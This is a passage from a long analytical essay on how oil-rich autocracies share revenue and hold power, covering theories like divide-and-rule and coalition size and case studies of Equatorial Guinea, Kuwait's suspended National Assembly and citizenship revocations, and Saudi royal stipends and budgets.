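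The family has kept its hold on power despite all this. Obiang, who took over in 1979, received an African Union delegation as president on 3 December 2026, according to the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *El Presidente Obiang Nguema Mbasogo recibe en audiencia a Albert Shingiro* (2026). Nine days earlier Teodorín, still vice president, had arrived in Cairo on an official visit, according to the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *Guinea Ecuatorial y Egipto buscan reforzar sus relaciones bilaterales* (2026). Diarra (2026) reports in *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026* that oil output is falling and a new capital is being built. The United States has barred the country's nationals since 2025.

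### Playing groups against each other

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, offers an explanation of how a ruler can rob nearly everyone and stay in power, even though the people he robs could remove him if they acted together. The paper presents a formal model of rulers like Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire.

In a hypothetical country, a northern and a southern group could overthrow the ruler together, but neither could do it alone. If the north proposes a revolt, the ruler can threaten it with punishing taxes and promise the south money before the south decides whether to join. If getting rid of him would be worth 10 to each group, he offers the south 11, and the south stays loyal. The north expects this, so it never proposes the revolt, and the south keeps quiet for the same reason. The ruler goes on robbing both groups without ever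 paying the 11.

The threat works only if the ruler can afford the bribe. Oil gives him money for bribes that he doesn't have to take from the population first, and foreign aid can do the same. Poverty also helps him in this model. People who produce little lose less to his taxes, so they have less to gain from removing him and are cheaper to buy off. Groups that care mainly about this year's income are also cheap to buy off, because the benefits of a better government would arrive over many years.

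Divide and rule is a plausible account of Equatorial Guinea, but it is very hard to check. When it works perfectly, nobody revolts and the ruler never buys off a rival group, so from outside the country would look the same as one where people are too frightened to revolt. The payments to Obiang's relatives do little to test the model, because it is about bribes to groups that might otherwise join a revolt.

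### How many people must the ruler pay?

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) start instead from the size of the ruling coalition. The ruler can reward its members with private goods that go only to them, such as cash, houses or contracts. He can also provide public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, including people whose support he does not need.

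Suppose a public good costs 500 and is worth 5 to each person. The ruler could instead give 5 to each member of his coalition. If he has 20 supporters, this costs 100 and he keeps the other 400. At 100 supporters the two options cost the same, and beyond that the public good is cheaper. The size of the population does not affect his choice. In a country of a million people, the public good would produce benefits worth 5 million, but a ruler with 99 supporters would still prefer to pay them a total of 495.

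Taxation can change the ruler's choice. If the public good is a road that raises business activity enough to bring in 300 in extra tax, its net cost to him is only 200, and he will prefer it once he has more than 40 supporters. A ruler who lives on offshore oil doesn't recover part of the cost this way.

The actual model is less all-or-nothing, because each additional unit of either kind of good is worth less to the person who gets it than the one before. Rulers therefore provide some of both. If *g* is the amount of public goods, *p* their price, *z* the private reward per supporter and *W* the number of supporters, the ruler's total bill is *pg* + *Wz*. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith value the goods at √*g* and √*z*. If public goods bring in no extra tax, their condition for the cheapest mix then reduces to:

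*Wz* / *pg* = *p* / *W*

The left side is spending on private rewards divided by spending on public goods. With *p* at 500, a ruler with 50 supporters spends ten times as much on private rewards as on public goods, while a ruler with 5,000 supporters spends ten times as much on public goods as on private rewards.

Supporters in a small coalition are also easier to keep. A challenger can offer a general more money this year, but he cannot credibly promise to keep paying once he is in power and has his own friends to reward. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, argue that supporters' risk of being dropped is greatest when the ruler needs only a few people and has many to choose from. Supporters then settle for less, and the ruler keeps the difference. By this logic, relatives have especially strong reason to stay loyal, since a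 new ruler would have little use for them, but some still rebel. Obiang came to power by overthrowing his uncle, and Qaboos overthrew his father.

Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, add that rulers shift from public goods towards private rewards the longer they stay in office. Obiang's 47 years fit that pattern, but Qaboos ruled Oman for almost 50 and the country kept its clinics. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, also raise a serious objection to the statistical case for the original coalition theory. They argue that its method introduces omitted variable bias, so effects attributed to coalition size may belong to other features of democracy. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of the example, but it weakens the evidence that real governments follow it.

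### Does neglect prevent revolt?

Eibl and Hertog would say that Obiang never built a welfare state because no mass movement threatened to take over the government. Under Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the lack of public goods could instead have come first and made it hard for a mass movement to form. Public goods include a free press and freedom of assembly, which help people organise, and a ruler with very few supporters provides little of either.

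They illustrate this with a simulated country, varying the size of the coalition from almost nothing to 1,000. Below 39 members, many people want change but cannot organise, so the ruler faces no credible threat of revolt. Above 662, they could organise, but the government serves them well enough that they do not want to. Between those sizes, the ruler has to respond to the threat of revolt. Up to 494 members, he does best by cutting public goods, which makes organising harder. From there to 662, he does best by providing more of them. Oil widens the range in which revolt is a danger, because there is more to gain from taking over the state. It also typically makes cutting public goods more attractive, since the ruler has little tax revenue to lose.

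Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then tested this on about 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They built an index of "core" public goods from civil liberties, radio ownership, general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. Where unrest was rising and coalitions were smallest, extra oil exports or foreign aid worth 10 per cent of GDP were associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. They found no such effect where coalitions were large.

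The theory says that oil should make no difference when unrest is falling, but its estimated effect was at least as large then as when unrest was rising. The data therefore give more support to the idea that oil helps autocrats keep people from organising than to the idea that autocrats do this in response to a growing threat. The data also end before Equatorial Guinea's oil boom.

The index leaves out health care, which does little to help people revolt. This omission matters for the comparison with Oman, where Qaboos built clinics while banning political parties. Both theories could be right about him if fear of revolution gives an oil ruler reason to provide services that make people less angry and to withhold freedoms that would help them act together. The simulated country has only one kind of public good, so it cannot represent that combination.

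### Why not share a little?

Giving away a tenth of the oil money and keeping the rest would not necessarily have reduced the risk to Obiang. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) use a theoretical model to show that transferring a small share of oil wealth can trigger a conflict, while transferring a large share can prevent one.

A transfer affects a potential rebel group in two ways, as Brookings' *Cash for peace* explains. It leaves less money in the government's hands to fight over, but it also gives the group money to fight with. Suppose oil brings in 100, and the group needs 10 to raise an army that would have an even chance of seizing whatever the government has kept. With no transfer, it cannot afford to fight. With a transfer of 10 it can, and a half chance at the other 90 is worth 45, far more than the army costs. Fighting stops being worthwhile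 only when the transfer exceeds 80, because a half chance at what remains is then worth less than 10. (This example is much simpler than the real model, and it assumes that the group keeps its transfer if it loses.)

A government that wants peace should therefore not start by sharing a little money and gradually share more. For a selfish ruler whose opponents are too poor to fight, giving them nothing may be safer than giving them a little, and giving them enough to guarantee peace would cost him most of the money.

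The danger depends on whether an armed group can seize the money. In Colombia, a 1991 reform sent more revenue to local governments, and guerrillas and paramilitaries took some of it to finance their operations. Cordella and Onder find that transfers to regional governments lead to higher consumption, but direct payments to individuals prevent conflict best because a movement would have to collect the money back from them. Armed groups would find it even harder to fund weapons from a clinic. Cordella and Onder's result gives Obiang a reason not to hand money to regional leaders, but it does not explain why he failed to build clinics.

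They also find that governments would break some promises that would be best for everyone at the time they are made. Some transfers that a government would willingly continue prevent conflict by strengthening a repressive regime, so peace is not good evidence that people have gained any power.

### Too many explanations for one country

The explanation that rulers faced no mass threat fits Equatorial Guinea well, though they did face other dangers. In January 1998 separatists from the Bubi minority attacked army posts on the island of Bioko, and the government responded with mass arrests. In March 2004 Zimbabwe detained a planeload of mercenaries on their way to overthrow Obiang. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to meet separatists with force, and better schools would not have stopped the mercenaries.

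But there are other possible reasons why no national movement formed. Equatorial Guinea's oil lies offshore, where rebels cannot easily reach it. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) studied 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 and found that oil windfalls made conflict worse in countries with large onshore reserves and reduced it in those with large offshore reserves. The paper attributes the difference to who can use the money to fight. Oman's early oil came from inland wells, so the two countries differed in where their oil was as well as in the threat they faced. The revolutionary left that frightened Gulf rulers in the 1960s had also lost most of its force worldwide by the time Equatorial Guinea had oil money.

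A narrow coalition could also explain the neglect, but this reasoning may be circular. If the main evidence that Obiang needs few supporters is that he pays few people, coalition size cannot also explain why he pays so few. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure coalition size separately, giving a country points for features such as a competitive party system and a chief executive who did not inherit office or win a rigged, unopposed election. Oman under Qaboos had neither feature, so by this measure its coalition was also small. A small coalition may make neglect possible, but it did not lead to neglect in Oman.

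Foreigners also made it easier for Obiang to rule without popular support. Foreign companies produced the oil, Riggs held the money, and Moroccan soldiers guarded him for years after he seized power. Eibl and Hertog accept that outside backing can replace a domestic coalition. But Oman also relied heavily on foreigners, and its British patrons pressed for development. The demands of foreign backers may matter more than whether a ruler has such backers. Foreign courts and regulators have confiscated Teodorín's property and fined Riggs, but no foreign government has helped depose Obiang, as Britain helped depose Said.

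Equatorial Guinea had all these conditions at once, and all of them make neglect more likely, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most. A national protest movement would provide better evidence, especially now that the oil is running down. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect a government that depends on taxes to concede more to protesters, and perhaps to democratise, while Eibl and Hertog expect a government without oil money to rely on repression.

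## Kuwait: an elected parliament the emir could suspend

Unlike Omanis and Equatorial Guineans, Kuwaitis had an elected parliament that could block laws and force ministers out. The National Assembly first met in 1963. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986 and later restored it both times. In May 2024, Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah suspended it for up to four years. Since then, his government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people.

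### Merchants, a council and a hostile neighbour

Before oil, the ruling Al Sabah family depended on the merchants who owned the pearling boats and trading ships, because their duties and loans supplied much of the ruler's income. Around 1910, several of the biggest pearl merchants moved to Bahrain to protest new taxes, and the ruler, Mubarak, had to give way to get them back.

In 1938, the year drillers struck oil in Kuwait, leading families elected a council of 14 members and pressed the ruler, Ahmad al-Jabir, to accept it. The ruler's cousin Abdullah al-Salim presided over the council, which claimed authority over the budget and the courts and abolished some unpopular taxes. It then tried to take control of the oil company's payments to the ruler. Ahmad dissolved it in December, after about six months, and closed its successor early in 1939. Kuwait exported no oil until 1946, so most of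 the oil money was still to come.

Jill Crystal's history of the period describes what followed as a trade, in which the merchants gave up their claim to a share of power and the rulers let them get rich. If she is right, the merchants alone cannot explain the strong parliament of 1963. Dubai's merchants also set up a council in 1938 that their ruler crushed, but Dubai never got a parliament with real powers.

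The political scientist Michael Herb, whose book *The Wages of Oil* (2014) compares Kuwait with the UAE, gives Iraq much of the credit for Kuwait's parliament. Iraq's prime minister claimed Kuwait as Iraqi territory within a week of its independence in June 1961, and Britain sent troops to protect it. The emir, Abdullah al-Salim, needed other governments to recognise Kuwait and Kuwaitis to support its independence. He called an election for an assembly to write a constitution, which he issued in 1962. *Will Kuwait's Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?* (Al Jasser and Brown, 2025) reports that voters elected two-thirds of that assembly and the ruling family supplied the rest.

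Eibl and Hertog expect a threatened oil ruler to offer clinics rather than elections. Abdullah al-Salim offered both, perhaps because the threat came from Iraq rather than from rebels at home. Clinics can win over people whom rebels hope to recruit, but they do little to persuade foreign governments that a small new state deserves protection. Kuwait's merchant families probably mattered too, since they were used to demanding a council and the emir had once presided over one, but the Iraqi threat better explains why he acted when he did.

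### What the Assembly could and could not do

Under the 1962 constitution, a bill became law only if the Assembly passed it and the emir ratified it. Any member could question a minister before the whole Assembly, a procedure called interpellation, and the elected members could then remove the minister by a vote of no confidence. They had less power over the prime minister. If they declared that they could not work with him, the emir chose whether to dismiss him or dissolve the Assembly.

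The Assembly also voted on the emir's choice of crown prince. In January 2006 it voted to remove a new emir, Saad al-Abdullah, who was too ill to take the oath. No other parliament in the Gulf had comparable power over a ruling family.

The emir appointed the prime minister and the cabinet without the Assembly's approval, and ministers sat in the Assembly and voted on everything except confidence motions. The constitution required at least one minister to be an elected member. By taking the others from outside, the emir could add about 15 votes to the 50 elected ones, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away* (2024). With everyone present, a majority was 33, so if the ministers voted together, the government needed only 18 elected members to pass a bill, while its opponents needed 33 of the 50. Ministers could also stay away from a session they disliked, which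 often led the speaker to adjourn it.

Elections were nonetheless free and fair, and they brought in tribal candidates, Islamists, liberals and members of the Shia minority. The Assembly gave political rights to naturalised citizens in 1994 and to women in 2005. But its members could not expect to form a government, and Kuwait had no law providing for political parties that could unite them. They could influence policy mainly by questioning ministers and blocking bills, and they did both often. By mid-2024 Kuwait had gone through 46 cabinets and 21 elections in 62 years.

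Emirs usually responded by dissolving the Assembly, which the constitution allowed as long as an election followed within two months. Since 2006 they have dissolved it ten times, and the Constitutional Court has annulled it three more times (Noh 2024, *Kuwait's Suspended Parliament*). A suspension is more serious because the emir sends the members home, calls no election and sets aside the constitutional articles that require one.

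### Two suspensions and two returns

The first suspension began in 1976, after a clash between the government and the Assembly. Al Jasser and Brown link it to a contest over the next crown prince, in which most members backed the candidate who lost. They date the suspension to 1978, but other accounts, including another by Brown, put it in 1976. In either case, the ruling family settled the contest while the Assembly was closed. The emir had said he would amend the constitution before restoring the Assembly, but it returned in 1981 with the constitution unchanged.

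The emir suspended the Assembly for the second time in 1986. It had been preparing to investigate the collapse of the Souk al-Manakh, the unofficial stock market, amid allegations of corruption in the ruling family. The suspension met little resistance at first, but dismissed members later built a protest movement, and many Kuwaitis rejected the weaker assembly that the rulers offered as a replacement.

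Iraq invaded in August 1990, before either side had prevailed. The ruling family fled and, at a meeting in Jeddah, promised leading Kuwaitis, including members of the opposition, that it would restore the constitution after liberation. The United States, which led the war to free Kuwait, pressed the family to keep its promise, and the Assembly returned in 1992. No one can know whether the protesters would have won without the invasion. The rulers' need for support at home and abroad, which had helped create the Assembly in the early 1960s, clearly helped to bring it back.

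### May 2024

Meshal became emir in December 2023 and criticized the government and the Assembly in his first speech. One of his complaints was his predecessor's amnesty for former members who had stormed the parliament building in 2011. In February 2024 the speaker struck a member's remark about that speech from the record, and the Assembly voted to put it back. The emir then dissolved the Assembly. The official notice, Al Diwan Al Amiri's *Amiri decree dissolves Nat'l Assembly*, gave the reason as "improper terms" used in addressing him.

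In the April election, 39 of the 50 members kept their seats. The emir postponed the opening session from 17 April to 14 May to allow time to form a government. Several members threatened to question ministers he had not yet appointed. They most wanted to question the acting interior minister, Fahad al-Yousef, about the withdrawal of citizenship, according to *حلّ البرلمان وتعطيل بعض مواد الدستور.. الكويت أمام اختبار سياسي قاسٍ* (عنان, 2024).

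On 10 May, four days before the session, the emir dissolved the Assembly and suspended seven articles of the constitution, two of them only in part.

| Article | What the suspended text required |
|---|---|
| 51 | The emir and the Assembly hold legislative power together |
| 56 (part) | Some ministers come from the Assembly, and the cabinet is at most a third of its size |
| 71 (part) | Decrees issued in the Assembly's absence lapse unless the Assembly receives them for review |
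| 79 | No law takes effect without the Assembly's approval |
| 107 | An election follows a dissolution within two months, or the old Assembly returns |
| 174 | Constitutional amendments need the consent of the emir and two-thirds of the Assembly |
| 181 | Nobody may suspend the constitution except under martial law, and even then the Assembly keeps sitting |

Brown (2024) points out in *Kuwait in Suspended Animation* that the last of these forbade exactly what the emir was doing, so he suspended it along with the rest. Brown also found that the order repeated the 1976 order almost word for word.

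The emir explained the dissolution on television. According to the text published in The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait’s National Assembly dissolved, constitution articles suspended for four years*, he accused assembly members of meddling in his choice of ministers and crown prince and of proposing wasteful spending. He said corruption had reached the security services and the courts. He also condemned people who had obtained citizenship by fraud and so taken benefits from deserving Kuwaitis.

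### Why he did it

The emir's complaint about gridlock had some merit. Brown, who has long criticised suspensions, agrees that too many people in Kuwait held a veto, which made decisions easy to block and hard to make. Money was one of the main subjects of dispute. A quarrel over welfare reform had kept the government from borrowing (Naar, 2024, *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends some constitutional articles*). The Soufan Center's *IntelBrief* (2024) reports that economic stagnation frustrated both the government's supporters and its opponents.

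But gridlock does not explain why this emir closed an Assembly that had yet to hold a working session. It had lasted for decades, and since 1992 emirs had dealt with it by calling elections. The succession fits the timing better. In June 2024 the emir named Sabah al-Khalid crown prince without the vote the constitution required. Al Jasser and Brown argue that he gained power over the ruling family as well as parliament. They note that he sidelined ambitious relatives and that a former interior and defence minister from the family went to prison.

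These explanations are compatible, since an emir tired of gridlock could also have wanted to choose his heir without a vote. The Muslim Brotherhood is a much less plausible explanation, because it had won only two seats.

Few Kuwaitis protested. Verfassungsblog suggests several reasons, including the emir's background in the security services, support from other Gulf governments, and disillusionment with democracy among Kuwaitis who envied their neighbours' growth. Kuwait also faced no threat to its existence in 2024 that would have made the emir seek a bargain with his critics. His predecessors had faced such threats in 1961 and 1990.

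### Who counts as Kuwaiti

With the Assembly gone, nobody could question the interior minister about citizenship, and the withdrawals grew into a mass campaign. By March 2025 the government had taken citizenship from more than 40,000 people. Some were accused of forging family ties. Others were artists and singers who had received citizenship for services to the country, or women who had acquired it through marriage. These women had followed the law at the time, so the campaign targeted more than fraud.

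Estimates of how many people have lost their citizenship vary. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) put the total above 50,000 in October 2026, in a week when the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar was reportedly among those affected. Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, estimates 70,000, or 250,000 to 300,000 with dependants. The larger figure is between a sixth and a fifth of the 1.5 million citizens that The National reports, though Stockwood calls it almost a quarter of the Kuwaiti population. The official count of Kuwaitis also fell only slightly during 2025, which is hard to reconcile with losses on that scale, even allowing for births. The campaign continues, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported another decision on 6 December.

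People often learn from lists in the newspaper that they have lost their citizenship. According to Stockwood, they have to hand in their identity documents and sign a waiver described as voluntary. They then get temporary papers as stateless people and a year to obtain another nationality, which is practically impossible for someone who inherited citizenship from a naturalised parent or grandparent.

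Appealing a nationality decision in court is no longer much help. According to Khaberni's *الكويت تحرم المتجنسين من حق الانتخاب والترشح* (2026), a Kuwaiti court classified these decisions as acts of sovereignty, which judges may not review, and amendments in April 2026 put the same rule into the nationality law. The government says it aims to protect the "national fabric".

On 23 August 2026 the emir also restricted the rights of naturalised Kuwaitis who still had their citizenship. Decree-Law 79, whose text appears in Al-Jarida's *صدور مرسوم بقانون بتعديل بعض أحكام المرسوم الأميري بقانون الجنسية الكويتية* (2026), denies them the vote and any seat in a representative body, elected or appointed. Its preamble cites the suspension order of May 2024. The decree took away political rights that naturalised citizens had won through the Assembly in 1994.

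### Former members in court

Two weeks later Kuwait's highest appeal court issued final rulings against former members of the Assembly. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) lists prison terms of one to three years for five of them. Musallam al-Barrak, a prominent opposition figure, received three years for spreading false news, but he was abroad. Saleh al-Mulla, one of the former members who had criticised the withdrawals of citizenship, received two years for challenging the emir's powers.

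Some of the cases began before the suspension. In 2023 the interior ministry made fingerprint and face scans compulsory, and several members and activists attacked the policy online. The court overturned 15 acquittals, mostly of former members, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026). It did not sentence those 15 to prison but required each to post bail of 1,000 dinars. On 8 September another court upheld former member Mohammed al-Mutairi's eight-year sentence.

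Prosecutions like these make it riskier to campaign for the Assembly's return, as dismissed members did in the late 1980s. Al Jasser and Brown thought in 2025 that anger over citizenship was the issue most likely to unite Islamists, liberals and leftists against the government. If they were right, the courts sentenced some of the people best placed to lead such an alliance.

### Is there a new constitution?

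The emir promised a review, but its form was unclear from the start. Brown described a committee that would draft amendments within six months, followed by a referendum or a vote in parliament. The text of the order reprinted by Star Vision News contains neither. Under that text, the emir receives a study of democratic practice and takes whatever action he considers appropriate.

Ten months after the suspension, Al Jasser and Brown reported that nothing had come of the promised committee. Stockwood wrote in September 2026 that constitutional revisions were under way, though it is unclear how far they have progressed. The four years end in May 2028. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) notes that Kuwait has no clear mechanism for bringing the Assembly back, since the emir suspended the article that would have required an election.

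### What happened to the benefits

There is little sign of a general cut in benefits for people who are still citizens. The clearest evidence of how they feel about one comes from a rumour that the government planned to raise the retirement age and reduce pensions. More than 2,300 teachers applied for early retirement before the government's spokesperson denied the rumour. Previously, a member of the Assembly would have asked the minister about it, and the minister would have had to answer. The emir still seems reluctant to cut benefits, as Eibl and Hertog would expect, but he has lost one of his better ways of finding out what people would tolerate.

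People who lose their citizenship and have no valid identity documents are cut off from state jobs, pensions, health care, schooling and bank accounts, Stockwood reports. The government made some exceptions for foreign wives of Kuwaitis, who could keep their jobs or businesses. The August decree also replaced the paper nationality certificate with an electronic one and put the interior minister in charge of the rules for cancelling or suspending the new one, so officials can end a family's benefits without a trial.

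### Did the Assembly cost Kuwait its diversification?

Herb argues that the Assembly protected citizens' benefits and that this kept Kuwait dependent on oil. In most countries, voters have reason to want private business to grow, because it employs them and its taxes pay for public services. In Kuwait, most citizens with jobs work for the state, and private firms mainly hire foreigners and pay little tax. A new port or factory brings ordinary Kuwaitis more traffic and more foreign workers, while the profits go to a merchant family. They do better if the oil money goes into public salaries, so they will vote for members who defend those salaries.

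Rulers in the UAE have different incentives. They own land and companies, so they profit from growth even when few citizens work in the businesses that produce it, and no elected parliament can stop them. Herb sees a drawback, though, because growth based on foreign labour has made Emiratis a small minority in their own country, which a parliament of Emiratis might well have resisted.

In December 2008 the Kuwaiti government abandoned a petrochemical venture with Dow Chemical under pressure from members of the Assembly, and Kuwait later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in damages. Verfassungsblog also describes governments that wanted financial reform facing parliaments that opposed austerity.

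I would not put all the blame on the Assembly, though.

Kuwait had no Assembly for roughly ten years between 1976 and 1992, and its economy still did not develop as Dubai's did, although an oil slump and a war make those years a poor test. Dubai had little oil, so its rulers needed other income sooner. The limits on the Assembly's power may also have done as much harm as the power it had. Its members could never form a government, so they were not responsible for balancing the budget and gained more from blocking a plan than from improving it.

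Kuwait's rulers began sharing oil money before the Assembly existed, and citizens of Qatar and the UAE receive generous benefits without a comparable parliament. The Assembly therefore did not create Kuwait's benefits, but it probably made them harder to cut. That effect is easy to overstate if the emir is also afraid to cut them.

The current suspension should be more informative. The Soufan Center expected the government to push ahead with infrastructure and foreign investment once it was free of the Assembly. In March 2025, after years of resistance in the Assembly, the government issued a debt law by decree that lets it borrow up to 30 billion dinars. But it could spend that money on salaries instead of infrastructure such as ports. If Herb is right, the economy outside oil should grow faster in the coming years, and pressure to cut benefits should increase.

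### Is voice that a ruler can suspend still voice?

Political voice has to be secure, and the Assembly's was not, because the emir could suspend it. But no emir did so for 32 years after 1992, even when its members attacked his relatives. In 2011 the emir accepted the resignation of a powerful prime minister after protests. If emirs left the Assembly in place because suspending it looked too risky, the rule against suspension did bind them, at least for those years.

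The political risk of closing the Assembly depended on conditions outside the constitution. Emirs had needed foreign protection and a united population against Iraq, and they had reason to expect protests if they closed it. By 2024 the Iraqi threat had faded and many Kuwaitis were tired of their parliament. The constitutional articles meant to protect the Assembly could not do so once the emir could suspend them too. By the strict definition, then, Kuwaitis had influence that sometimes came close to voice, but not voice itself.

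That influence still gave citizens considerable, though incomplete, protection. Al Jasser and Brown think that mass withdrawals of citizenship would have been unthinkable with a resistant parliament in place. The government did withdraw citizenship from political opponents in 2014, while the Assembly was sitting, but not from tens of thousands of people.

After the first two suspensions, Kuwaitis got their old constitution back. Even if that happens again by 2028, the emir's decrees will have changed the electorate unless someone reverses them. Some people who voted in 2024 will no longer be citizens, and others will be citizens without a vote.

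## Saudi Arabia: who receives the oil money

Unlike Kuwait, whose Assembly could make a minister explain the budget, Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. The cabinet approves the budget, and then the king does. The king can use a decree to change it later or to direct an unexpected surplus, according to the U.S. Embassy in Riyadh's *cable 08RIYADH573* (2008). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman now heads the cabinet as prime minister and chairs the Council of Economic and Development Affairs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Crown Prince*, 2026).

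About half of the government's reported spending goes on state pay, social benefits and subsidies, mostly for citizens. It is much harder to find out how much the royal family gets, and some oil money never passes through the budget.

### Dividing up the 2025 budget

In 2025, the last full year before the war with Iran, the Saudi government spent SR1,388 billion (about $370 billion), according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s budget deficit widens to $25.3bn in Q4 2025*. Oil brought in SR607 billion, taxes SR389 billion and other sources SR116 billion, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance, leaving a deficit of SR277 billion. Oil revenue covered 44 per cent of spending and was only slightly larger than the state's wage bill.

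The 2026 estimates in the table come from Al-Eqtisadiah's *51 % من الإنفاق في الميزانية السعودية للأجور والمنافع الاجتماعية والإعانات* (2026). The ministry reported the first two 2025 amounts, and the others were calculated from Al-Eqtisadiah's growth rates.

| Type of spending | 2025 (SR billion) | Share of 2025 total | 2026 estimate (SR billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pay | 575 | 41% | 575 |
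| Goods and services | 316 | 23% | 323 |
| Capital projects | 169 | 12% | 182 |
| Other | 135 | 10% | 122 |
| Social benefits | 99 | 7% | 110 |
| Financing costs | 54 | 4% | 71 |
| Subsidies | 36 | 3% | 48 |
| Grants | 6 | under 1% | 5 |
| **Total** | **1,388** | | **1,436** |

The Saudi government spent about SR709 billion on pay, social benefits and subsidies in 2025. That is about $9,500 for each of the country's roughly 20 million citizens, compared with oil revenue of about $8,000 per citizen.

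Only part of the spending on state salaries and subsidies gave citizens a share of the oil money. A nurse works for her salary, so only the amount above what her work would otherwise earn is a share of that money. Nobody can measure this amount across a whole civil service. In addition, some state employees are foreigners, and part of the subsidies goes to companies.

Free schools and hospitals also need buildings, equipment and medicines, which fall under other rows of the table. The government spent SR213 billion on education and SR279 billion on health and social development in 2025. These totals include teachers' and nurses' pay, so adding them to the pay bill would count that pay twice. The SR249 billion for the military also overlaps with the pay bill, because it pays Saudi soldiers as well as foreign arms manufacturers.

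These figures largely leave out the benefit of cheap energy. If a barrel of oil would sell for $70 abroad and Saudi consumers get it for $30, they gain $40, but the budget may show only lower revenue. The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Budget Statement FY2026* defines the subsidies it does list as transfers to public companies and private projects, and gives the wheat subsidy as an example. The ministry's tables also list no royal stipends.

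### What the princes received in 1996

The most detailed evidence on the royal family's income is a November 1996 cable from the US embassy in Riyadh. Reuters' *Royal family costs Saudi Arabia $2 billion a year* (2011) reported on the cable after WikiLeaks obtained it. The finance ministry's Office of Decisions and Rules paid every member of the Al Saud family a monthly stipend from birth.

| Recipient | Monthly stipend |
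|---|---|
| Surviving son of the kingdom's founder | $200,000–$270,000 |
| Grandchild | about $27,000 |
| Great-grandchild | about $13,000 |
| Great-great-grandchild | about $8,000 |
| Most distant relative | about $800 |

Recipients could also get bonuses of up to $3 million for marrying or building a palace, according to WL Central's *Grifters of 'Al Saud, Inc.'* (2011). The embassy estimated that the stipends cost about $2 billion a year when the government's annual budget was $40 billion. A few thousand people therefore received 5 per cent of the budget. Divided equally among the country's 13 million or so Saudis, the money would have come to roughly $150 each.

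The largest royal fortunes are too big to have come from stipends alone. The embassy thought that King Fahd and the defence minister, Prince Sultan, had about $10 billion each, according to Green Left's *Saudi Arabia* (2011). A prince on the highest stipend would need about 3,000 years to collect that much.

In the cable, the embassy wrote that the princes' largest other source of money was probably "skimming from the approximately $10 billion in annual off-budget spending". That figure was the total cost of programmes that a few senior princes controlled, and the embassy did not estimate how much of it they kept. Because this spending was off-budget, it added another $10 billion to the $40 billion.

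The cable named two of these programmes, one for the holy mosques in Mecca and Medina and one for the defence ministry's strategic storage. The finance ministry had no oversight of either. Some of the money must have paid for real construction, since the mosques got much larger.

Prince Al-Walid bin Talal, a billionaire investor, complained to the US ambassador that the revenue from a million barrels a day went entirely to "five or six princes". At about $20 a barrel, that would have been $7 billion a year, so he was probably describing much the same money. Green Left reports only that these princes controlled the revenue, which is a safer reading.

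Princes had other ways to make money. Some borrowed from banks and did not repay, and others seized land and sold it to the government at a large markup. A prince could also sponsor a hundred foreign workers and charge each of them up to $150 a month.

Some of the money also went to people outside the royal family. The same office paid permanent stipends to other families and honoured promises that senior princes had made to commoners. Crown Prince Abdullah's weekly audiences drew dozens or even hundreds of petitioners, most of whom left with money or other help. Princes thus used part of their income for patronage, which makes it hard to separate the rulers' share from the citizens' share.

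All these accounts rely on a single cable, and much of its information came from bankers, businessmen and princes with grievances. The scale of the stipends is believable, but the amounts are rough. There is no comparable evidence for recent years. The stipends would have taken 0.5 per cent of the 2025 budget if they still cost $2 billion a year, or 5 per cent (SR69 billion) if they had kept their 1996 share.

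### From many princes to one

King Abdullah, who came to the throne in 2005, began reducing his relatives' privileges. By 2007, according to a later US cable that Reuters reviewed, he had disconnected the government-paid mobile phones of thousands of princes and princesses and cancelled their permanent hotel suites in Jeddah. He also cut back the visas that let junior princes profit from foreign workers. Prince Salman, then governor of Riyadh, and another senior prince wanted to confront him about the cuts, but they backed down because Crown Prince Sultan refused to challenge the king.

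Salman became king in 2015, and his son Mohammed went much further than Abdullah had. For decades, senior princes had run the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the National Guard almost as private domains, each with its own budget and armed men. Mohammed became defence minister in 2015. In 2017 he replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince, and the king dismissed another cousin, Mutaib bin Abdullah, as head of the National Guard.

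On the day Mutaib was dismissed, the authorities began detaining princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Al-Walid bin Talal was among them. The government later said it had recovered more than SR400 billion in cash, property and other assets through settlements. It did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this was stolen money and how much the detainees paid for their release.

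A couple of years later, Steffen Hertog, the political scientist who co-wrote *From Rents to Welfare*, said in Financial Advisor that there had been "a fuzzy border between state finances and senior princes", but that only the king and the crown prince still had direct access to state money. The same article reports that the state oil company, Aramco, paid the government $162.9 billion in 2018, and that outsiders don't know how much of it, if any, went to the royal family.

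The change may have left more money for everyone else, because fewer princes could skim from the state. It also removed rivals who could have limited the crown prince's spending. Under Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a ruler who needs fewer supporters would spend relatively less on public goods. The 2025 budget shows no obvious sign of this, since spending on both education and health rose, but a single year is weak evidence.

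### The Public Investment Fund

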